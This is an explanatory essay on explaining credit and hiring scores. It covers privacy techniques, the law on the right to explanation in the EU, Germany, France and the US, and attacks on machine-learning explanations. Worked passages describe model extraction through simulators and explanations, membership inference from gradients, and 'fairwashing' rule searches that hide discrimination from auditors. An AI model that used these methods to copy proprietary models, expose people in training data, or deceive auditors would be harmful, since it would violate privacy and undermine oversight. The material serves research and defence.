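Goethals uses ranges of values to make explanations *k-anonymous*, meaning that the publicly known details in them fit at least k people. The bank could tell Lisa that she would have needed to be three to six years older, live in Antwerp and earn $60,000. Three women in the data match the age range, sex and city. But the bank's model would reject one of them, Ingrid, who is 26 and earns $60,000. The model accepts only two of the four ages in the range, so the advice is right half the time.

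Results on six real data sets were better. With groups of at least ten people, the banded explanations were right 85 to 100 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 to 100 percent when Goethals anonymised the whole data set first. Explanations lost more quality for minorities, because fewer people resemble them.

*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), however, reports that this kind of grouping greatly reduced the validity of explanations in most cases. Grouping also fails to protect people when everyone in a group shares the same private detail. If all three women earned $60,000, Lisa would know Fiona's income without knowing which of them was Fiona.

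*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee. The producer adds random noise so that changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the producer chooses ε. With ε at 1, that factor is about 2.7. For an average of n ratings, a standard method adds noise with an average size of

range / (n × ε)

With ratings from 0 to 100 and ε set to 1, the noise averages 0.02 points for 5,000 applicants but 20 points for five. If the employer published just one of B's ratings with this protection, the noise would average 100 points. Differential privacy can therefore protect statistics about a large group, but it can't give a useful answer about B alone.

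C may not need to see B's record to improve. C can use the 2-point gap and the effect of C's own ratings, which reveal little about B. C needs B's record mainly to show that the employer treated the two of them unequally, and a court or auditor could examine it on C's behalf.

### What a simulator gives away

The employer may also want to keep its formula secret. If it hides the weights but offers a simulator that returns exact scores, C can work out the whole formula with four queries. C first enters the real ratings and gets 69. Raising only the test rating by 10 gives 74, so its weight is 5/10, or 0.5. Raising only experience by 10 gives 72, and raising only the referral by 10 gives 71, so their weights are 0.3 and 0.2.

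Researchers call this *model extraction*, and it also works on larger models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models they had trained on commercial services. One was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With d inputs it has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 exact probabilities are enough to solve for them. Copying a model of census data on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

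Producers can make extraction slower in three ways:

- **Rounding.** If the simulator rounds scores to the nearest whole point, the difference between two scores can be wrong by up to 1 point. C can reduce the effect by making a bigger change. Moving the test from 0 to 100 gives its weight to within 0.01, or to within 0.05 if the simulator rounds to the nearest 5 points. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect, while rounding to two or three weakened the attack without stopping it.
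- **Bands.** Suppose the simulator shows only whether a record reaches 70 points. C needs 2 more points on the test, 3.33 on experience or 5 on the referral. The weights are in inverse proportion to these numbers, which again gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the simulator accepts only whole numbers, C gets about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21 after roughly 16 queries. For simple two-way classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries when they saw only the decisions.
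- **Query limits.** These do little to protect a short formula, because applicants can share their results. They are more useful for large models. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries to copy a neural network from its decisions alone.

If a producer offers an exact simulator for a short formula, anyone who can do the algebra can work out the formula from its results, so it would be fairer to publish the formula for everyone.

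People can also learn about a formula without a simulator. *Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (2016) describes how users of a service that ranks people by their social connections could change their own profiles and work out the formula's weights from how their scores changed. Others try to reconstruct a formula from the published order and public data. *TRIVEA* (2023) points out that such a reconstruction imitates the scoring and sorting together, because the scores are hidden.

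Several formulas can also produce the same order. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) fitted formulas to a panel's vote for most valuable player and found more than one that reproduced the top three, though none of them necessarily reflects how the panel decided.

### Extraction from explanations

An explanation can reveal even more than a score. The Shapley values for C's score were −1.4 for the test, −1.5 for experience and +4.8 for the referral. If the employer also publishes the average ratings, C can recover the formula from this one explanation, without making any queries, by dividing each value by the difference between C's rating and the average. This gives weights of 0.5 for the test (−1.4/−2.8), 0.3 for experience and 0.2 for the referral.

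*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations based on *gradients*, which show how fast the result changes as each input changes. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the model. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can recover a small neural network with d inputs and one layer of h units from about h × log h gradients. Using ordinary outputs instead would take at least about d × h queries. With 100 inputs and 50 units, and ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 200 queries against 5,000.

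Since then, researchers have found ways to attack models using other types of explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks. In one study, an attacker who saw counterfactuals used 1,000 queries to build a copy of a model that matched about 93 percent of its decisions. A newer attack recovers some decision trees exactly. Other explanations are much less useful to attackers, and Oksuz and colleagues warn against comparing results from studies that give attackers different powers.

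Most of these attacks need many explanations of records the attacker has chosen, but a rejected borrower usually gets one explanation of one real record. The risk to trade secrets is therefore greatest when a producer answers unlimited questions from anyone, and is a weaker reason to refuse a single applicant an explanation.

### Exposing the people in the training data

Explanations can also reveal information about people whose records the producer used to train the model. In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A person's presence in the data can itself be sensitive. For example, if a lender trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that they had counselling.

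*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) describes an attack that uses gradient explanations to guess whether a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to make a model more certain about the records it has seen, so small changes to one of those records have little effect on the result. The numbers in the record's gradient explanation are then all small and vary little. The attacker guesses that the record was included if the variance of these numbers is below a chosen threshold.

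The attack worked on shopping data with 600 factors and hospital data with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on census data and diabetes records, which had far fewer factors. Memorisation probably explains the difference. The hospital model was 98 percent accurate on its training data and 52 percent on new data, while the census model was 85 percent accurate on both. A short scorecard is therefore likely to be much safer than a large model that has memorised past applicants.

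Explanations that show people the most influential training records pose a greater privacy risk. Shokri and colleagues used them to reconstruct almost all of some data sets. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records have more influence on a model.

In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods and reported that their attack found up to 74.9 percent more leakage than earlier attacks. They also reported that their countermeasures removed 46.5 to 95 percent of the leakage and made the explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Babaei, Wang and colleagues successfully attacked counterfactuals with methods that others had designed for synthetic data. These methods worked because counterfactuals, like synthetic records, are realistic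 substitutes for real records.

The risk varies widely. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on credit data in which an attacker could identify about 5 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly naming 1 percent of the people outside it. In several tests on two other data sets, the same type of attack performed about as well as guessing.

An explanation can also expose the person who receives it. Anyone who knows the employer's weights and averages can work out C's ratings from C's Shapley values. For the test, dividing the Shapley value of −1.4 by the weight of 0.5 and adding the average of 82.8 gives C's rating of 80. C might post the explanation online without realising that it reveals these ratings. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack that reconstructed people's data from Shapley reports produced with Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A query limit would not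 help once a report has leaked, so producers need to protect stored explanations as carefully as the original data.

### How a true-looking explanation can mislead

When a producer withholds its model for any of these reasons, people have to take its explanations on trust. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a producer to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for one reason and give another. The paper proves that a user cannot detect such a lie from a single explanation given by a remote service, because the service can invent a rule that fits the result and leaves out the discriminatory factor it used.

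Several explanations together may expose a lie. If an employer tells one applicant that everyone with a test result below 82 failed, but another applicant got an interview with 80, the explanation must be false. But applicants can find such a contradiction only if they compare their results.

An explanation can also mislead without being false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. A rejected applicant would have got the loan if they had belonged to that group or earned twice as much. The bank can truthfully cite the income and leave out the group.

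The search program from Aïvodji and colleagues' *Fairwashing* automates this kind of deception for a whole model. It generates many short lists of rules that imitate the model and looks for those with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is the share of decisions on which the rules disagree with the model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The producer uses β to set how much weight appearing fair gets, and λ to keep the list of rules short.

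Suppose a model accepts 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. One list of rules disagrees with 5 percent of the model's decisions and has a gap of 18 percentage points between the acceptance rates of men and women. Another list of the same length disagrees with 10 percent and has a gap of 5 points. When β, the weight given to the gap, is 0, the program selects the more accurate list. When β is 0.5, the first list scores 0.115 and the second 0.075, and the program selects the second because a lower score is better. The producer could then show an auditor rules that match 90 percent of the model's decisions but hide most of its discrimination.

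### Ways to check a partial disclosure

In an *in-camera review*, a court or regulator examines confidential material without showing it to the other party. The reviewer could compare B's and C's full records and run the employer's formula on both. The EU's Court of Justice adopted this approach to disputed trade secrets and third-party data in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which the next section covers. But C cannot point out a mistake that the reviewer misses. The reviewer also needs enough technical skill and some assurance that the employer handed over the formula it actually used.

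An independent auditor can test many decisions instead of one. If 1 percent of explanations are wrong, a random sample of 300 cases has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong explanation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). For the same chance of detecting an error that affects one case in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases. The auditor, not the producer, should choose the cases from real past decisions, because a producer that chose them could prepare for the test.

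People can also pool their data without the producer's help. If A, B and C share their ratings and scores, they have three equations for three unknown weights and can solve them. They can then check whether the same formula gives D's and E's scores. Model extraction uses the same method, so measures that prevent copying, such as rounding, also make the check less precise.

In 2018, two German organisations began the OpenSCHUFA campaign, which asked people to donate their credit reports so that journalists could look for patterns in the old secret score. Volunteers may differ from other borrowers, so such a collection can reveal suspicious cases but cannot reliably show how common they are. It also puts many people's private records in one place.

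Cryptography offers a way to check a calculation without seeing all of it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues set out how this could work for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before applications open, the employer publishes a *commitment*:

c = H(formula, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and r is a secret random number that prevents outsiders from testing guesses at the formula. The code does not reveal the formula, but it would change if the employer later substituted another one. The employer makes similar commitments to the applicants' ratings before it ranks them.

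It can then send C a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof could show that the committed formula gives C 69 points and that exactly two of the other committed records score higher. C's computer can check the proof without learning the weights or anyone else's ratings. Kroll and colleagues also apply these tools to random draws, which would let applicants verify a lottery that chooses between rules.

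Such a proof cannot show that B's ratings were correct when the employer entered them, or that the formula is fair. Even if the employer proves that gender is not an input, for example, the formula may still use a proxy for it. The employer also has to make its commitment in advance, so the method cannot settle disputes about earlier decisions.

Proofs for a weighted sum require little computing, but proofs for large models still require a lot. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be acceptable for a disputed job application, but not for every post in a social media feed. X could still prove a random sample of its rankings, which would help to answer the complaint that outsiders can't confirm that its published code matches the live system. *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, extends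 the approach to explanations, so that a producer can prove it calculated an explanation correctly from the committed model.

Stoyanovich and Goodman accept audits, proofs and reverse engineering as valid methods, but object to using them in place of disclosure. Testing a system after the fact puts the burden on the people it ranks, who may spend a lot of money and find nothing. A proof helps only those who know what to ask for, and people who design their own test cases may merely confirm what they already suspect. Stoyanovich and Goodman think the producer should bear the burden, since it can explain its system at the lowest cost. They compare leaving the burden on the people ranked to letting food manufacturers hide their ingredients and expecting customers to test the products.

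Their objection is strongest where C has to start and pay for the check, and weaker where the producer sends a proof with every score or pays for regular audits by someone it did not choose. Disclosure alone would not remove the need for such checks, because a disclosure can be false, just as a food label can, and most customers rely on an inspector to find out whether a label is accurate.

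## What can a person who has been scored or ranked demand to know?

A rejected borrower or job applicant who wants to know more than the producer volunteers has to rely on the law. What they can demand depends on where they live, whether a person or a computer made the decision, and whether the producer is a company or a public body.

In the EU, the main right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes an automated decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Producers of scores, regulators and courts disagreed for years about how much that phrase covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in detail in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

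### A phone contract for 10 euros

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost only €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her creditworthiness too low. The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court and argued that it did not have to tell her anything more because the rest was protected as a trade secret.

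The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it had disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing. But the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month, so the agency had apparently explained a different calculation to her.

The City of Vienna had to enforce the 2019 decision but refused because it thought the agency had told CK enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The table lists the minimum disclosures the expert identified and how the Court of Justice later responded to each.

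| The expert's list | What CK could do with it | Response of the Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Check for mistakes | She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used |
| The mathematical formula | Recompute her score | A complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation |
| The value she received for each factor | See what lowered her score | No specific ruling |
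| The intervals within which different data earn the same value | See how close she was to a better value | No specific ruling, but it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that the agency had told her the truth | If the agency objects, a court or regulator examines other people's data and decides what she may see |

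For example, an interval might cover ages 25 to 34, and everyone in it would get 40 points. With the first four items, CK could have calculated her own score, as borrowers can now do with their new SCHUFA score. The fifth would also have let her look for signs that the agency had made up the formula just to show her.

### An explanation instead of the formula

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the agency cannot meet its duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The agency also cannot use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse an explanation.

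The court derived this from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. A page of coefficients would not help most of them, but it could help someone who has an expert. The judgment does not clearly settle whether such a person may have the formula as well as the explanation. It cites guidelines under which a producer does "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm. The court's objection also applies only to complex formulas, and a simple one, such as a short table of points, may be the clearest explanation available.

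The words "actually applied" matter most for someone in CK's position, because they require the agency to explain the assessment that the phone company received. The court held that this includes explaining why its result differed from the score CK had seen. A producer with an unreadable model would probably break this rule if it explained a simpler surrogate model as if it were the real one.

The court suggested that a counterfactual could be transparent enough. For example, the agency might tell CK that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years. This would be useful to her and reveal little of the formula. But a true counterfactual can leave out a discriminatory factor, as in the bank example in the previous section. CK must also be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so a counterfactual that left out the role of her sex should not be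 enough.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice gave her no direct way to do this. She can check her own data under the general right of access. If the agency believes the rest of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

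An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a general exclusion. A producer can therefore no longer end a dispute by invoking trade secrecy, but the person scored may depend on a judge or an official to notice a false explanation. That can take years. CK won her first court decision in 2019, and in 2025 her case was still going back to a court in Vienna.

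### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right applies only to automated decisions, which under Article 22 of the GDPR are decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supply a number and that the bank decides. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score counts as the decision if the bank relies heavily on it. After the ruling, borrowers had to prove how heavily a bank had relied on a score, although they cannot see how the bank makes its decisions.

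Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier on 21 October 2026, in the lead case of four that it sent back for retrial. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. A man asked SCHUFA about his data in 2023 and received a table of the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. For inquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain the difference.

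A court in Dresden ordered the German credit bureau SCHUFA to disclose information about a man's score, including the weights of the criteria that affected it most. The Federal Court of Justice set this order aside because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him. He must now show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made a decision against him at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. SCHUFA cannot do this just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

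Under this presumption, if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows, the court assumes that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA calculates a score only after it has lost them a loan or a flat. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what to improve has no right to this information.

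The objection has some force, because an explanation is more useful before a refusal than after it. People can still use the general right of access to check their data in advance, but they will not learn from it which entries matter. Oddly, the rule could also give people a right to an explanation of the scores that banks saw but not of the one SCHUFA calculates for them. SCHUFA told the court that it calculates its "base score" only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to companies. If that is true, Pfitzer notes, nobody can demand an explanation of it under the GDPR.

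The word "solely" leaves another gap, since a bank can have an employee review each application. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive reduces this gap for consumer loans. Member states must let borrowers ask the lender for an explanation whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing of their data, even if an employee makes the final decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026.

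### How specific must the explanation be?

In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret (Blasek, 2025). The court's 2026 judgment removes that protection from part of the information. If an automated decision has taken place, a credit agency must explain how it arrives at its rating for each type of data it used and how it weights the types against one another. Listing the types with ratings from "++" to "–", as SCHUFA did in its letter, is not enough. The agency must also address obvious questions, such as why the same person received very different scores. It still does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe each step.

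Two lower courts had already tried to say what a good explanation would contain. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 on the case of a woman who had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative entries about her. The court required SCHUFA to:

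- list the factors in order of their influence on her score, starting with the largest
- explain how changes to individual data would alter the result
- clarify whether data about her neighbourhood played a part
- explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk.

The last item is easy to overlook, but someone who knows only their score cannot tell whether it is bad. For example, an 86 percent chance of repaying sounds good to most people. It means that about 14 of every 100 such borrowers would default, while a lender may be used to only two or three defaults per 100.

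SCHUFA did not have to reveal its formula or its comparison groups. The court noted that SCHUFA had already announced a fully transparent score, and saw no plausible reason to refuse the woman a detailed explanation of the old one. IHK Saarland, citing the court's press release, reports that general information was not enough and that the data protection authority in the state of Hesse had to act against SCHUFA. The authority could choose how to do so. The court allowed an appeal. By then, more than seven years had passed since the woman applied for the loan.

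LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of a regional court in Bavaria, gives the most precise instruction on what must be disclosed. A woman had applied to one bank after another for small loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and been refused each time. The court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of each piece of data by stating what her score would have been without it. It also awarded her €3,000 in damages.

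SCHUFA's new score can illustrate the method. The 28-year-old in the earlier example has 733 points, but would have 768 without the current account she opened recently. She learns how her own data affects her score, but not how many points other people would get.

The court also foresaw that leaving out one piece of data at a time can hide its effect. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from anyone with three or more recent credit inquiries, and a borrower has four. If the agency leaves out any one of them, three remain and the score does not change, even though the four together lower it by 40 points. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar data in such cases and state the score without the whole group.

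The method still cannot show the effect of something missing from a record. The 28-year-old gets no points for a mortgage because she doesn't have one, so there is nothing to leave out. To show her this effect, an agency would have to calculate her score as if she had a mortgage. The result can also depend on how the model handles missing values. If a model penalizes an unknown address history, leaving out a short one could lower the score and make the short history look like an advantage.

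### Germany's section 37a

Germany has now written some of these duties into its Federal Data Protection Act as section 37a, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the section's wording as recommended by the parliament's legal committee in April, and the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published the act on 18 May. Anyone who produces the scores that the section covers must disclose four things on request. The examples in the table are invented.

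| What the producer must disclose | What a borrower might learn |
|---|---|
| The borrower's data and the criteria used for the score | The agency used two late payments and three current loans |
| The weighting of categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that affect the score most | Late payments count twice as much as current loans |
| How informative the particular score is | Of 100 people with this score, about six default |
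| The scores produced and who received them | A phone company received a score of 94 percent on 3 December |

The producer must answer in clear and simple language within the GDPR's normal time limit, which is one month unless the request is complex. It must keep the necessary information for a year. The person can also contest the decision, state their point of view and have a human decide.

The third duty goes beyond the GDPR. The Federal Court of Justice held in October that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how informative a score is. The court also found the phrases "most strongly", used in the Dresden order for the criteria that affect the score, and "informative value", used for the score itself, too vague. Section 37a uses both phrases. A statute can be more general than a court order, but people who sue under it would be wise to specify what they want, such as the five criteria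 with the largest effect and the default rate among people with the same score.

Section 37a also bans some data from these scores, including age, sex, names, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. SCHUFA's new score awards points for time at the current address. The section does not define address data, so a court may have to decide whether the ban covers this.

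It is unclear how many people can use the new right. In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, interprets § 37a as applying directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. A borrower might therefore have no claim to the weights if a loan officer seriously considered other evidence before refusing the loan. For scores outside Article 22, the authorities still expect producers to consider the section's lists of banned data and permissible debts when judging whether their own use of personal data is lawful.

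The wording of section 37a does not require a person to have been refused before asking for the weights. But if the section covers only automated decisions, and a score counts as an automated decision only when it harms somebody, people who haven't yet been refused may again go without an answer. The October judgment concerned requests made before the section took effect, so this question is still open.

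If a lender has used automated processing to personalise the price of a loan, the same act requires it to tell the consumer before they sign. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the lender only has to disclose that the price was personalised, not the customer's profile or how it affected the interest rate.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would clarify when companies may use automated decisions for contracts, even where a human could make the decision instead. Another amendment would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Critics fear that companies would use it against people gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The German authorities were still applying the existing Article 22 when they adopted their position on section 37a on 26 November 2026.

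### French public bodies

French law asks more of public bodies than the GDPR asks of companies, and a body cannot escape the duty by letting an official sign the decision. If it bases a decision about a person even partly on an algorithm, it must say so. On request, it must also explain in an understandable form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
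- the parameters and, where relevant, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations that the algorithm carried out.

The third item comes close to formula disclosure for one person. If the employer in the applicant example were a French public body, it would have to tell C that the test had a weight of 0.5, so C's rating of 80 earned 40 points, and give the same details for experience and the referral. C could then check the total of 69. C would not learn B's ratings, and the body could withhold legally protected secrets.

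In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added the condition that a public body that leaves a decision entirely to an algorithm must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked in the person's case. The body therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control. In effect, this bars some machine-learned ranking algorithms from making such decisions alone. The GDPR contains no such general ban.

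Parliament made an exception to this right in university admissions, where many people would most like to use it. School leavers apply to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. The state publishes the code for the central part of the platform, which offers places according to lists of applicants that each course draws up. Many courses begin their lists with a program that calculates a score from grades and other data. The duty to disclose parameters and weightings does not cover these local calculations. Applicants can ask for the criteria, how the course examined applications, and the educational reasons for the decision on their own application, but they cannot demand the weightings.

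The student union UNEF tried to obtain the University of the Antilles' admissions procedures, but in 2019 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that only applicants could ask for such information, and only about their own applications. The Constitutional Council accepted this limit on disclosure in 2020 because it protects the confidentiality of admissions panels. But it required each institution to publish a report after the admissions round stating its criteria and, where relevant, how far it used an algorithm.

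Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish what panel members said about an applicant, but a weaker reason to withhold weights that a course fixed before the panel met. An applicant who learns that a course considered "grades in science" still cannot tell whether they counted for a tenth of the score or half of it. If the course published the weights after the round, nobody could use them to game that year's list, though next year's applicants could unless the course changed them.

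### Drivers and other platform workers

Ride-hailing drivers have used the GDPR to find out how companies allocate work and detect fraud. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, which both ran their European operations from the Netherlands.

Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not automated because its staff reviewed such cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the reviewers had a real influence on the outcome, and that their involvement seemed little more than symbolic. If symbolic review were enough, any producer could avoid having to explain its decisions by paying someone to approve them.

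The court also treated several less drastic processes as automated decisions, including how the companies matched drivers to passengers. Ola had assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which it used to allocate rides. The companies had to explain the factors behind such decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand them. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court found that these concerns did not justify withholding an explanation of decisions that affected drivers' income.

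The drivers won the case but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not adequately carried out the judgment on the deactivated accounts.

The EU's Platform Work Directive makes much of this a general duty, so workers do not have to establish it in court. It covers anyone who works through a digital platform, including the self-employed. By their first day of work, the platform must tell them which decisions its systems make or support, the main parameters the systems use, their relative importance, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the result. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a human review.

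The directive improves on the GDPR by also covering systems that only support a human decision, and by giving workers' representatives more detailed information, which they can have an expert examine. If drivers are told that "acceptance rate" matters a great deal, a union with data from a thousand drivers can check whether that is true, while a single driver can do little with the information.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that has missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and must rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

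### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on admission to education. The person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

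Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of applicants and then chooses whom to interview, a rejected applicant could still ask what part the ranking played. The right applies against the employer that used the system, not the company that built it, so the employer will need enough information from its supplier to answer. The "main elements" it must explain are also less specific than the weightings that section 37a or the French rules require. Where other EU law already gives people the same right, Article 86 does not add to it.

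It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in the part of the act that applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems on this list, and in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, but a company would probably reply that no system officially counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. People therefore can't count on Article 86 before December 2027.

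### Credit and hiring in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but in consumer credit its rules are older than Europe's and easier to use. A lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complete application. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, even if the lender finds its own model too complex to explain. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the applicant must also receive the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it.

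These reasons can be short on detail. According to the official commentary on the federal rules, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises against giving more than four reasons. An American borrower gets a short answer quickly and without proving anything, while a German borrower may be entitled to the weights but could have to go to court to get them.

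Applicants can also obtain a copy of their credit report and dispute mistakes in it, which the credit bureau must investigate. A lawsuit filed against Eightfold in California in January 2026 tries to extend these rights to hiring. Many large employers use Eightfold's software, which scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants from outside sources without their knowledge and that its scores are therefore "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold denies this and says it uses data provided by applicants and employers.

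If a hiring score counts as a consumer report under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must give the applicant a copy and a chance to respond before rejecting them because of it. An applicant could then see, for example, that a system had scored them 2 out of 5 because it overlooked a qualification, and could ask for a correction while the job was still open. They would not get the formula, because the act gives people rights over reports about them but not over how scores are calculated.

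In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on algorithmic hiring scores that supported a similar reading of the act. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The act did not change, so courts can still adopt that reading, but applicants can no longer cite the guidance as the regulator's position.

### The Houston teachers

When a public body produces the score, Americans can also rely on the Constitution, which bars the state from taking someone's job or property without due process. Teachers in Houston used this argument against their school district, which rated them partly by how much their pupils' test results exceeded a statistical prediction. The district used these ratings to decide whose contracts to end. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its program secret, so no teacher could check a score.

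In May 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The court reasoned that without access to the data and the program, a teacher could not tell whether a score was right or the result of a typing error. Even a proven error was hard to correct, because the model compared teachers with one another. A change to one teacher's data could alter everyone else's score, and the district did not want to pay for a new calculation. The right to correct one's own record may therefore not be enough for a person ranked against others, because the producer must also be willing to run the ranking again.

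The court treated trade secrets differently from the Court of Justice. If a secret algorithm cannot meet the requirements of due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. The company can keep its secret, and the court did not suggest that SAS should hand its program to the teachers or a judge. This remedy protects people who can't afford an expert, because nobody has to examine the program. But it works only where a court can forbid the use of the score, and the US Constitution does not require a private employer to give due process.

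The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards their legal costs.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has come closest to a general right like Europe's. Regulations under its privacy law took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions about people have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. Significant decisions include those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care.

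A company must tell people before it uses such technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards, people can ask what the company used the technology for, how its logic worked and what the outcome was in their case. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn how the employer's system processed their data to rank them and what role the ranking played in the rejection.

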